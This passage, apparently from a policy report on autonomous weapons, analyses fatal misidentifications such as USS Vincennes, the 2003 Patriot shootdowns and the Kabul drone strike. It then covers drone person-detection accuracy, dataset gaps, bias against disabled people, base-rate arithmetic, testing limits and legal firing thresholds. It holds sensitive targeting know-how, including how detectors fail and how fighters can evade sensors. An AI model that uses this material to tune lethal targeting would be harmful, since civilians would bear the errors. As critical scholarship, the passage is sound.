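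That contrast is weaker than it was in 2016, because language models can now apply rules that nobody has broken down into exact conditions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. The best models averaged about 95 per cent and the weakest averaged 81. The models did well on questions about positive identification and hostile intent.

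But one sample question states that the model's unit "identifies hostile intent from an opposing force", and the model then has to say how much force the rules allow. A soldier at a checkpoint has to identify that intent first. The test measures knowledge of the rules, which is useful for software that advises a headquarters, but it provides little evidence of whether a machine could judge the driver of an approaching car. Suchman's point about the situation therefore still holds, even if her point about exact instructions is now weaker.

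### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The flight's route led towards the ship, and the Vincennes shot the plane down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a long endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who defended the ship's captain, Will Rogers.

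The crew first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then picked up a military transponder code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and reported the aircraft as an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had set the equipment to listen at the airfield's range, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it moved away, so the signal may have come from another plane. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else challenged the label.

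The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crew member reported that it was losing altitude, and three others came to believe this too. The airliner was in fact climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The decision to shoot came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly, but the crew misidentified it as an F-14 and misreported its altitude. The system's makers had never claimed that it could identify aircraft types, which remained a human task. The equipment still contributed to the errors. Its listening range had to be adjusted by hand, and Crowe suggested examining a way to show on the ship's large display whether a contact was climbing or descending.

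Captain Rogers believed that the aircraft had shown hostile intent. The year before, an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS Stark had killed 37 sailors, and the navy had revised its rules to emphasise that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Crowe argued that neither the false F-14 label nor the altitude report was likely to have decided the matter. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for a ship in battle, gave off no radar signals that would identify it and ignored warnings. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide.

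Each argument in Crowe's defence is reasonable by itself, but together they left the airliner almost no way to appear harmless except to answer the radio. The airliner was inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide, but he replied that an attacker might use one as cover. It would have been suspect even without the military code, because an attacker could switch that code off. It was climbing, but it could still have attacked from that height. Crowe also faulted its crew for not monitoring the distress frequency.

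Crowe's own first account had contained similar errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the normal air corridor. Fogarty contradicted him on all three points. Iran stressed the corridor when it took the United States to court, arguing in its *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990) that the aircraft was on a scheduled flight along an international route.

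### Patriot batteries, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were so broad that the Tornado's flight path met them.

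Other safeguards failed too. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew had an incomplete picture of the air traffic. They saw what seemed to be a missile coming at their radar, had about a minute to respond, and fired in self-defence. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

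In this case, the software misclassified the object as a missile aimed at the battery. Such a missile would have been a hostile act, so nobody would have needed to infer intent. But people had chosen the criteria and sent the battery into crowded airspace without all its equipment. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the system had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

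### Baghdad, 2007

On 12 July 2007, two US Army Apache helicopters were supporting troops who had come under fire in eastern Baghdad. One crew saw a group of men in the street and reported five or six with AK-47 rifles. The crew asked permission to fire, and the unit on the ground gave it after confirming that it had no soldiers there. The crew reported a man with a rocket-propelled grenade launcher only after receiving permission. The man was Namir Noor-Eldeen, a Reuters photographer, who was pointing a long camera lens round the corner of a building towards American vehicles.

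The helicopter's gunfire killed Noor-Eldeen and most of the men around him. It wounded his colleague Saeed Chmagh, who died when the crew fired on a van that had stopped to pick him up. That second attack also wounded two children in the van. Army investigators concluded that the crew had reasonably perceived a threat and had followed the rules. Soldiers who reached the scene reported finding a grenade launcher and at least one rifle, so some of the men were probably armed.

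People had to interpret a grainy picture from the helicopter's camera. The crew obtained permission to fire on the basis that the group was carrying weapons, before anyone mentioned a launcher. When Noor-Eldeen crouched at the corner, his movements matched what the crew already expected from an armed group near American troops.

### Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport. Three days later, US forces were expecting another attack and looking for a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. Drone crews followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He stopped at a building that analysts associated with Islamic State, gave colleagues lifts and loaded the car with containers of water, which analysts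 suspected were explosives.

A missile struck the car after Ahmadi reached home, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The military initially described the strike as self-defence against an imminent threat to the airport, but admitted the mistake on 17 September. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, found no violation of the law and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. The drone's video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, but he thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

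No public finding attributes the mistake to automatic classification. Analysts watched a man run errands on camera for eight hours and interpreted the errands as preparation for a bombing. They did not revise this interpretation because they could fit each new stop into it.

### What better software would have changed

A program that read the altitude directly from the Vincennes's radar would have detected that the airliner was climbing. This is an advantage of machines, which don't misread numbers out of fear. But if engineers had given that program Crowe's signs of hostile intent, it might have fired even with the correct altitude, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship from a military airfield without answering warnings.

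Better classification could have prevented the Patriot deaths, because a Tornado and a missile differ physically. In Baghdad, software might have distinguished a camera lens from a rocket launcher, but the crew already had permission to attack men with rifles. The Kabul analysts needed to know things that images of the car could not show, such as who employed Ahmadi and what the containers held. A phone call to the aid organisation might have answered both questions, but it would have risked warning a real bomber.

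These four cases show how much applying a condition based on behaviour depends on what the observer already believes. A battle or a bomb warning can make an ordinary movement look like the next step of an attack. A machine given the same warning as an assumption would start from the same premise. The cases are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often such judgements fail.

Orders for uncrewed weapons could reduce this dependence by requiring a hostile act before the weapon fires, whenever no person is in danger. Soldiers may act on a prediction because they could die if they wait, but a drone can wait for the first shot when nothing else is at risk. The army would lose some drones as a result. The rule would not have applied to Captain Rogers, who had a crew to protect, and it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot system had already classed it as an attack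 in progress.

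## How sensors and classifiers decide what someone is

Orders to soldiers use words such as "uniform", "rifle" and "hostile act". A weapon that follows such an order has only numbers from its sensors, which a series of programs turns into a label such as "soldier". Engineers use much the same programs to find lost hikers and to look for guns in schools. Armies publish very little about how well their systems perform, so most of the public evidence comes from this civilian work.

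### From pixels to a label

A visible-light camera measures reflected light, and a thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm things give off. How much either can reveal about a person depends largely on how much ground each pixel covers. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of a decade of research, describes Gorgon Stare, an American surveillance system that could watch an area 10 km square from 7,000 metres, with each pixel covering about 15 cm. A man's shoulders would then be about three pixels wide. Small drones capture more detail because they fly much lower, but a wide-angle lens offsets some of that gain. In one collection of drone pictures of crowded beaches, some people measure only two pixels. The overhead view also makes people harder to detect, because engineers developed most detectors on photographs taken from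 the ground. When researchers tried two well-known detectors on aerial pictures, accuracy fell by 50 per cent for one and 30 per cent for the other.

A detection network searches the image for patterns like those in its training examples and draws a box around each. Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, write each detection as

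d = (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, s, c)

Each detection consists of four numbers that mark two corners of a bounding box, a confidence score and a class label. The program keeps a detection only if the label is "person" and the score exceeds a threshold, then draws the box on an operator's screen. An autonomous weapon could use the same test to release a munition.

A classifier's score usually lies between 0 and 1, but it can be read as a probability only if someone has checked it on images like those the system will process in use. Without that check, a score of 0.9 can't be taken to mean that the classifier is right nine times in ten.

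Tracking software then links the boxes in successive video frames, so that the system follows one moving person instead of detecting a new one in each frame. This removes some errors, since a shadow that resembles a man in one frame often doesn't in the next. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), a study of drones that search for missing people, found that a short memory across frames cut false alarms from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame. Tracking helps less with a bush that looks like a man in every frame. The software can also swap two people when they cross paths, so that a track that began on a soldier continues on someone else.

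### What the accuracy figures count

Researchers test a detector on images in which people have already marked the right answers. Suppose the test images contain 100 soldiers. The detector draws 80 boxes labelled "soldier", and 60 of them are on soldiers.

- *Precision* is the share of the detector's calls that are correct, here 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent.
- *Recall* is the share of the soldiers that it found, here 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent.

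Some studies report error rates instead. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), which is about detecting drones rather than people, uses the false discovery rate and the false negative rate, which are 25 and 40 per cent in this example.

Lowering the threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. *Average precision* summarises this trade-off for one class. Researchers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve. *Mean average precision*, or mAP, is the average precision averaged over all classes. It also depends on how closely the detector's box must fit the correct box. Researchers usually measure fit by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. mAP50 requires a fit of at least 0.5, while mAP50-95 averages the results for minimum fits from 0.5 to 0.95.

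None of these numbers is the chance that a given strike would be wrong. Mean average precision combines results from many thresholds, but a weapon fires at only one. Recall measures the share of soldiers the detector found and doesn't count the other people it wrongly labeled as soldiers. Precision comes closest, but it holds only for the mix of people in the test images (the next section works through the arithmetic). It also measures only whether the label is right, so testers count a uniformed medic labeled "soldier" as a success, even though the law protects medics from attack.

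Even specialists can interpret these figures too favourably. Sarmah and colleagues describe their system as "highly reliable when it flags a detection", but they measured a precision of 57.4 per cent and a recall of 41 per cent on a standard set of drone images. More than four in ten of the boxes it drew were wrong, though some may have been badly fitted boxes on real people. In the team's own flights, at 15 to 30 metres, the detector did much better, but it still missed people standing near banners and people whose clothes blended into the grass.

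### A military data set with no civilians in its labels

Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, tested a small detector on KIIT-MiTA, a collection of 1,700 drone images of military scenes with more than 4,100 labelled objects. They made four versions of the images and trained the detector separately on each. The results, in per cent, cover all the classes together:

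| Version of the images | Precision | Recall | mAP50 | mAP50-95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 73.2 | 67.1 | 60.3 | 37.4 |
| Simulated thermal | 75.2 | 62.3 | 68.0 | 46.6 |
| Simulated night vision | 71.3 | 66.2 | 70.1 | 48.4 |
| Light fog, blur and uneven contrast | 62.4 | 55.5 | 69.4 | 46.7 |

Even on the clearest versions, more than a fifth of the labels were wrong and the detector missed between 32 and 38 per cent of the objects. Fog and blur gave the worst precision and recall but nearly the best mean average precision, so a buyer who looked only at mean average precision might conclude that fog does not impair the detector.

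The thermal results cannot show how the detector would perform with a real thermal camera, because Shuvo and colleagues made the images by turning ordinary pictures grey and recolouring them with a palette that runs from dark to bright. In these images, a warm engine under a tarpaulin would look no brighter than a cold one.

The KIIT-MiTA dataset has seven classes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. A detector trained on it can output only those labels or nothing. It has no label for a civilian, armed or unarmed, a medic or a surrendering soldier. If a farmer walks into the picture, the best possible result is that the detector ignores him. It could score 100 per cent on every measure in the table and still give an attacking soldier and a surrendering one the same label.

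Engineers could add classes, which would help with some distinctions. A surrendering soldier, for example, may have his hands up. But *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that data sets often contain too few such people to learn from.

"Armed civilian" is a harder class to add. People labeling the training images would have to know which men with rifles were fighters, and where fighters wear ordinary clothes, they can look exactly like armed civilians. A network trained on identical pictures with different labels can learn only how common each label was. Newer models accept a written description instead of a fixed list of classes, so an operator could type "armed civilian" and get a score, but the picture still wouldn't show whether the man was a civilian.

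### Tests on unfamiliar ground

Video frames taken a fraction of a second apart are almost identical. If researchers randomly split the frames from one flight between the training and test sets, the test set will contain near copies of training images. The detector can then score well by having learned the terrain from that flight, which does not help it over new terrain.

Venkat and Anjali measured how much near copies of training images in a test set can raise a detector's score. They took a public collection of 2,898 thermal images from drones and inferred from the file numbering that it came from 39 blocks of recording. The published training and test sets both contained frames from every block. On that split, their own detector found 32.7 per cent of the people. When they kept whole blocks out of training and tested on those, it found 12.3 per cent. In both tests, they set the threshold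 to allow about one false alarm in ten frames. They call the comparison exploratory, and the two tests also differed in other ways, so near copies may not explain the whole drop. In a republished version of another collection, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images.

The researchers made their detector tiny so that it could run on a cheap computer powered by a drone's battery. YOLO11n, a widely used small detector, did far better on the blocks kept out of training, but still found only 54.5 per cent of the people.

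False alarm rates also varied by location. Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's threshold using mountain-search images from one location. At other locations, the same threshold produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false detections as they had allowed. An army that set a firing threshold on its own training range could face the same problem abroad. When a larger model on the ground checked the drone's 16 strongest detections in each frame, the share of people found rose from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent, but false detections did not clearly fall.

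They also flew a drone over a trail. At 117 metres, a person walking in red on bright gravel was among YOLO11n's 16 strongest detections in up to 92 per cent of frames. At heights of 60 metres and above, a person in ordinary earth-coloured clothes who stayed still, lying in the open, sitting by a tree or half under branches, was among them in at most 7.5 per cent of samples. When the same person put on a bright vest, the figure rose to as much as 100 per cent at 90 metres and 95 per cent at 60. The flights covered one site on two afternoons, and clothing, posture, height and cover varied together, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

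Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker. The detector had achieved 78.6 per cent precision and 84 per cent recall on a benchmark, but it produced no useful lead in the search. It missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. However, a drone that combined thermal images from many angles found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest, flying about 35 metres up at only one metre per second.

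The effect of missing a person depends on what the software is for. A weapon that fails to detect a man lying in the grass does not shoot him, but if a program that counts civilians around a target before a strike misses him, the commander would underestimate the harm. The result with the vest also suggests a problem for any weapon that uses a colour camera to find people. Soldiers wear earth tones to be hard to see, while many civilians wear bright clothes, so a detector like this one might find civilians more easily.

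### What each sign looks like from above

Engineers who want software to pick out fighters have to choose observable signs. A useful sense of scale comes from police search images mentioned by Venkat and Anjali, which were taken from about 300 metres and had pixels that each covered 4 cm.

**Uniform.** At that scale a person's torso is about a dozen pixels across, enough to show the general colour of the clothing and perhaps the outline of a helmet. A medic's armband about 10 cm wide would be two or three pixels wide, and less than one pixel on Gorgon Stare's images. As resolution falls, the sign that protects the medic therefore becomes undetectable before the uniform does. Hunters and security guards may also wear camouflage.

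In an aerial image at about 4 cm per pixel, a 90 cm rifle held level would measure about 22 pixels by one or two. If a man carried it upright, a camera looking straight down would show little more than a dot. Hoes, crutches and camera tripods have similar outlines. Even a clear view of a gun does not establish a man's status, as SIPRI notes, because men also carry guns to hunt and fire them at celebrations.

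**Vehicle type** is the best sign of military status for an object such as a tank. A seven-metre hull is about 175 pixels long at 4 cm per pixel, and nearly 50 in Gorgon Stare's images. Very few civilian vehicles have a turret. Pick-ups, vans and lorries are just as easy to detect, but civilians use them too.

Movement tracking can measure speed, direction and who is moving with whom, but not purpose. SIPRI gives the example of groups that walk together carrying weapons, which in some communities is how people go hunting or attend religious festivals. Someone running could be a civilian fleeing shellfire or a soldier attacking.

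A drone can often establish where someone is without recognising anything about the person. If a system treats location as a sign of status, that sign applies to everyone in the area, including residents who could not leave and farmers who have returned. SIPRI (2024) drew attention to the assumption that men of a certain age in a particular place are lawful targets. People made that assumption long before AI, and an engineer can build it into software by drawing a line on a map and adding a class for adult men.

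A system can require several signs at once, such as a uniform, a rifle and a position beside an enemy trench. This reduces mistakes, possibly by a great deal on an open front line, but it helps less when protected people also show the same combination of signs. A hunting party is armed, moves as a group and keeps to remote country, so checking for group movement and a remote location as well as weapons does little to distinguish hunters from fighters.

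### Guns and things that look like guns

*Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) reports that errors arise mainly because handheld guns are small and partly hidden by hands and bodies, and because background objects can resemble them. It proposes that software also consider the person's posture, since people hold a pistol differently from a phone. Training images can also be unrepresentative. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) reports that public collections contain few Indian scenes and concentrate on guns and knives. For that study, researchers used a smartphone to film 15 scenes with blunt weapons, then combined them with public images of guns and knives to make a set of 7,959 images. The three labels, "gun", "knife" and "blunt object", describe what someone is holding but not what it is for.

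The best-known field case happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Taki Allen, a student, was eating crisps while waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice. Omnilert software, which analyses footage from the schools' security cameras, flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Police arrived, handcuffed and searched him, and found a crisp packet. Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* quotes Allen as saying, "They had a gun pointed at me."

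The state's inspector general for education found that the packet alone had not caused the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, with something extending slightly beyond his fingers near his hip. Matthews (2026) adds in *What is Omnilalert?* that the object's reflective surface also contributed. So posture helped cause a false alarm here, though it might reduce false alarms in another system. Allen and three other students allege in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent. If so, the score would have exceeded the 0.85 threshold in this report's earlier invented example of armed men.

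Omnilert's staff had passed the alert on, but the school district's safety officials caught the error and cancelled the alert within two minutes, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025). The principal did not notice the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer eleven minutes later.

Such alerts were common. Omnilert's reviewers discarded 96 per cent of what the software flagged in the county, and of the alerts they forwarded over two years, fewer than one in a hundred required a call to the police. Matthews points out that some students had replica guns, so the software was not wrong 99 per cent of the time, but a flag rarely led to a real threat in a place where guns are scarce. A student wounded in a shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert over the opposite error, alleging that its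 system failed to detect the attacker's pistol before he fired. The court has not ruled on that claim.

Changing the sensor doesn't necessarily help. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) described a school that had agreed to help train a Wi-Fi-based detector, then switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

### Uneven errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that race played a part in the alert. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software does not take race or gender into account. But a program can ignore race and still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people, for example because dark hands against dark clothing give it less contrast. Only a comparison of error rates between groups would show whether the software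 is biased, and the Banner's account of the findings does not include one.

SIPRI distinguishes two kinds of possible harm. A system may misidentify protected people as targets, or it may fail to detect them. In SIPRI's example of the first, software might class people with psychosocial, intellectual or sensory impairments as hostile because they shout or do not respond to a warning. A deaf man who keeps walking towards a checkpoint would be in danger from human guards too, but they might notice that he is signing. In its example of the second, a system trained without images of people in wheelchairs overlooks them when estimating how many civilians are near a target.

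War widens the gap between the people in a system's training data and the people it observes. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. Pre-war training images would therefore show a population with fewer crutches, wheelchairs and missing limbs. Crutches are a particular worry because their length and shape could lead software to mistake them for rifles, although no public study seems to have tested how often this happens.

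SIPRI derived these examples by reasoning from the literature, five expert interviews and a workshop where 15 specialists discussed hypothetical cases. It did not measure error rates. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, expect the real effects to be subtler than policy debates suggest. SIPRI thinks developers can reduce the problem with more representative images and tests on different groups, but cannot remove it entirely. A sensible minimum would be to publish precision and recall separately for women, children, older people and people using mobility aids. An average over everyone would barely change if the system missed every wheelchair user, because they are a small share of most crowds.

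### Weapons in service

None of the studies above tested a weapon that an army uses. Fielded systems may be much better, because armies can afford sharper cameras, larger models and far more training images than a university team. But those systems also have to work in smoke, at speed and against people who are trying to hide. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only in part, so even armies' own tests may leave much unknown.

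No army appears to have published the precision or recall of a weapon that selects people, the threshold at which it fires, or its error rates for different groups. Outsiders usually don't know which classes the software can assign, either. The Zaporizhzhia drone is an exception, because Ukrainian specialists recovered its code, but there is no public information on how often its software confused a propane tank with some other large metal cylinder.

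## What an error rate means for the people under the sensor

How often a weapon that selects people strikes lawful targets depends as much on the base rate, the share of lawful targets among everyone it observes, as on its error rates. Even if an army published the error rates, readers could not work out from them alone how often the strikes hit the right people.

Take an invented detector that flags 95 per cent of fighters as targets and 3 per cent of everyone else. An army uses it over a town of 1,000 adults, 20 of them fighters, and over a trench system holding 1,000 people, 950 of them fighters. On average it would produce these results:

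| | Town | Trenches |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 20 | 950 |
| Others present | 980 | 50 |
| Fighters flagged | 19 | 902.5 |
| Others flagged | 29.4 | 1.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 99.8% |

With the same software, about three in five flags in the town are on people who aren't fighters, compared with about one in 600 in the trenches.

The trench figure is too favourable, because many of the 50 others would be medics, chaplains and badly wounded soldiers in the same uniforms as the fighters. A real detector would probably flag far more than 3 per cent of them. If it flagged all 50, the weapon would attack every protected person there, even though about 95 per cent of its flags would still be correct.

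### The calculation in odds

Bayes' rule gives the same results in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag counts as evidence that a person is a fighter. It is the share of fighters the system flags divided by the share of other people it flags, here 0.95 ÷ 0.03, or about 31.7.

- **Town.** The odds that a random adult is a fighter are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying 1/49 by 31.7 gives 0.65. To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.65 ÷ 1.65 = 0.39.
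- **Trenches.** The odds start at 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. Multiplying by 31.7 gives about 602 to 1, a probability of 0.998.

A commander rarely knows the base rate. If the town held 5 fighters instead of the expected 20, about 14 per cent of the flags would be right, but no single flag would look any different. The total would fall from about 48 flags to 35, which might alert the commander. But if the false-positive rate were also 4.4 per cent instead of 3, the total would stay at about 48.

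*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that regulators should focus on the classification algorithm instead of the weapon's outcomes. An inspector who examined only the algorithm could not tell whether to expect 39 per cent or 99.8 per cent, because that depends on where the army deploys the weapon. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes more account of location. It considers lawful use likely in limited situations, such as undersea, where no civilians are present.

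Suppose the army wants 95 per cent of its flags in the town to be right, which means odds of 19 to 1 after a flag. Call the false-positive rate *f*. Then:

19 = (1/49) × (0.95/*f*)

*f* = 0.95 ÷ (49 × 19) ≈ 0.001

The detector must therefore flag no more than about 0.1 per cent of non-fighters, or one of the town's 980, which is roughly a thirtieth of its present rate. Adding a second check with the same error rates would meet that limit, since 3 per cent of 3 per cent is 0.09 per cent, but only if the two checks' errors were independent.

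### Proving a rate of one in a thousand

A detector that makes no errors in 100 tests might still have an error rate of 1 or 2 per cent. Under the statistical rule of three, *n* independent trials without an error give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule follows from the chance that a detector with error rate *f* makes no errors in *n* trials, which is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1 per cent, that chance falls to 5 per cent after about 3,000 trials.

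The army would therefore need about 3,000 error-free encounters with people who are not fighters, or roughly 4,700 if the detector falsely flagged one of them. The detector would also need an error rate well below the target rate to have a fair chance of passing. A detector with a true error rate of exactly 0.1 per cent would fail the 3,000-encounter test 19 times out of 20, while one with a tenth of that rate would pass about three times in four.

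An army could feasibly record three thousand encounters, but those in which the system correctly flags fighters provide no evidence about false positives. Salako and Muhammad (2026) find in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records that count failures without separating false alarms from misses can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

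The encounters must also be independent, so 3,000 video frames of one farmer are closer to one encounter than to 3,000. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that independence is at best approximate for software that makes one decision after another in the same surroundings.

Their work on cars also points to the difficulty of finding out what the right answer was. If a car brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't show braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. A strike creates the same problem for any rule based on hostile intent, because nobody can observe what the dead man would have done. If the army then records the dead as fighters by default, mistaken strikes won't count as errors and its error rate will look very low.

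Even a sound test's results apply only to similar conditions. A false-positive rate measured in one village in summer may not hold in another in winter, when people wear heavy coats and carry firewood. If the improved detector's false positives rose by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4, as in the drone study described earlier, the share of correct flags in the town would fall from 95 per cent to between 85 and 92 per cent.

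Enemy fighters also adapt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that ways of defeating sensors develop alongside the sensors, and that some are as simple as dressing like civilians. This can make the flags less reliable even if the detector treats civilians as before. Suppose the town's fighters change their clothes and the original detector now flags only half as many of them. It would flag 9.5 fighters and the same 29.4 others, so only 24 per cent of its flags would be right. Engineers might lower the threshold to find the missing fighters, but this would also flag more civilians, and the 3,000 old encounters would not show how the new setting performs.

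For much rarer errors, testing alone becomes impractical. To show a rate of one in a million, an army would need about three million encounters without an error. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports more generally that some systems need such high reliability that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could demonstrate it, and that assessors must add evidence from design and verification.

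### When to fire

Let *p* be the probability that a person is a lawful target, given everything the system has observed and the base rate. Let *Cw* be the cost of a wrongful strike and *Cm* the cost of missing a lawful target. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *Cw*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *Cm*. Firing is the cheaper choice only if

*p* > *Cw* / (*Cw* + *Cm*)

The threshold is 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad, and 95 per cent if a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a miss. In the town, where a flagged person has a 39 per cent chance of being a fighter, firing would make sense only to someone who thought missing a fighter was at least one and a half times as bad as killing the wrong person.

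The formula applies to *p*, not to the classifier's score. Using the same cut-off score in the town and the trenches would mean accepting very different risks of killing the wrong person. An army that wanted the same certainty in both places would have to require much stronger evidence in the town.

Any cut-off implies a ratio between how bad the two kinds of error are, even if nobody chose that ratio. If the 0.85 in the earlier example of armed men were a true probability, the cut-off would treat a wrongful death as about 5.7 times as bad as a missed fighter. An engineer might have picked 0.85 only because it gave good results on test images.

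Schmitt and Schauss propose nearly the same comparison for human commanders. In their formula, the value of the military effect multiplied by the chance of achieving it must exceed the value of unintended harm multiplied by the chance of causing it. Both chances depend on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly. For an attack on a person, the chance that the weapon kills is usually the same on both sides of the formula, so it cancels out and leaves the threshold above. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically because nobody can calculate these values precisely, but a weapon with a fixed cut-off has to apply some such calculation mechanically.

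### Whether the law allows the trade

The law presumes civilian status but tolerates some doubt. That doesn't mean it allows any threshold the formula might produce. If planners decided that losing an enemy commander was four times as bad as killing the wrong person, the threshold would drop to 20 per cent. Under the formula, they could then attack someone who was four times as likely to be a civilian as to be the commander. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, regards such results as a fatal defect of pure balancing.

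Haque instead argues that, whatever the military gain, soldiers may not intentionally kill a person unless they reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty they need depends on the harm each possible mistake would cause. Haque gives extra weight to the harm of killing because he considers killing morally worse than letting someone die. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise this, soldiers who see three armed men posing no immediate threat need the highest level of certainty to attack. They need less if the men seem about to attack a similar number of people, and only the minimum if many more lives are at stake.

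Others would set the minimum differently or do without one. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which usually means more likely than not, and argues that giving killing extra weight above that point counts it twice. *In Dubious Battle* rejects a threshold approach and treats killing under uncertainty as part of a general theory of decisions. Schmitt and Schauss report broad agreement only on the low bar that evidence must be more than speculative.

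Haque's structure seems to suit a machine best. Requiring a minimum probability protects people from a planner who puts an enormous value on one target, and a minimum is easier to inspect than a ratio of harms. The town detector's flags would fail even the preponderance test (more likely than not), so an army could not justify a strike there on a flag alone.

Governments have sometimes set such limits themselves. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities, according to Schmitt and Schauss. A similar order for autonomous weapons could fix a minimum probability and let commanders raise it but not lower it. The order would have to specify how to estimate the base rate, or a commander could meet the minimum by assuming a large share of the town's people were fighters.

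The formula also omits the option of waiting for more evidence. Haque would require soldiers to accept whatever risk is needed to reach the necessary certainty, or else hold their fire. When a drone has no friendly troops nearby, waiting often does little harm.

### One flaw, many weapons

A false-positive rate describes one encounter, but residents pass the same sensors repeatedly. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, someone who walked past once a day would have about a 31 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in a year, if errors were independent. In practice errors would cluster on particular people. A man whose crutch looked like a rifle might be flagged every morning, while most residents might never be flagged.

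Weapons that run the same software can all make the same mistake. Suppose 100 drones each encounter one man on crutches. If each drone independently has a 1 per cent chance of misidentifying the man it sees, the average is one wrongful strike, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. If instead there is a 1 per cent chance that the latest update makes every drone mistake crutches for rifles, the average is still one wrongful strike, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 100.

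Soldiers can also all make the same mistake, for example when a briefing tells them to look for a white Corolla. But they differ in eyesight, experience and willingness to question an order, so some of them may notice the mistake. Identical drones don't differ in these ways, and they could all strike before anyone had investigated the first death. Because they share software, however, engineers can correct every drone at once if someone discovers the flaw and the drones can receive the update.

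Releasing software in stages would limit the damage. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for driverless cars in which a small early deployment limits the risk while evidence of safe operation builds up. An army could do the same with a few supervised drones, but it would have to start again after a major update or a move to new terrain.

### Whether beating soldiers is enough

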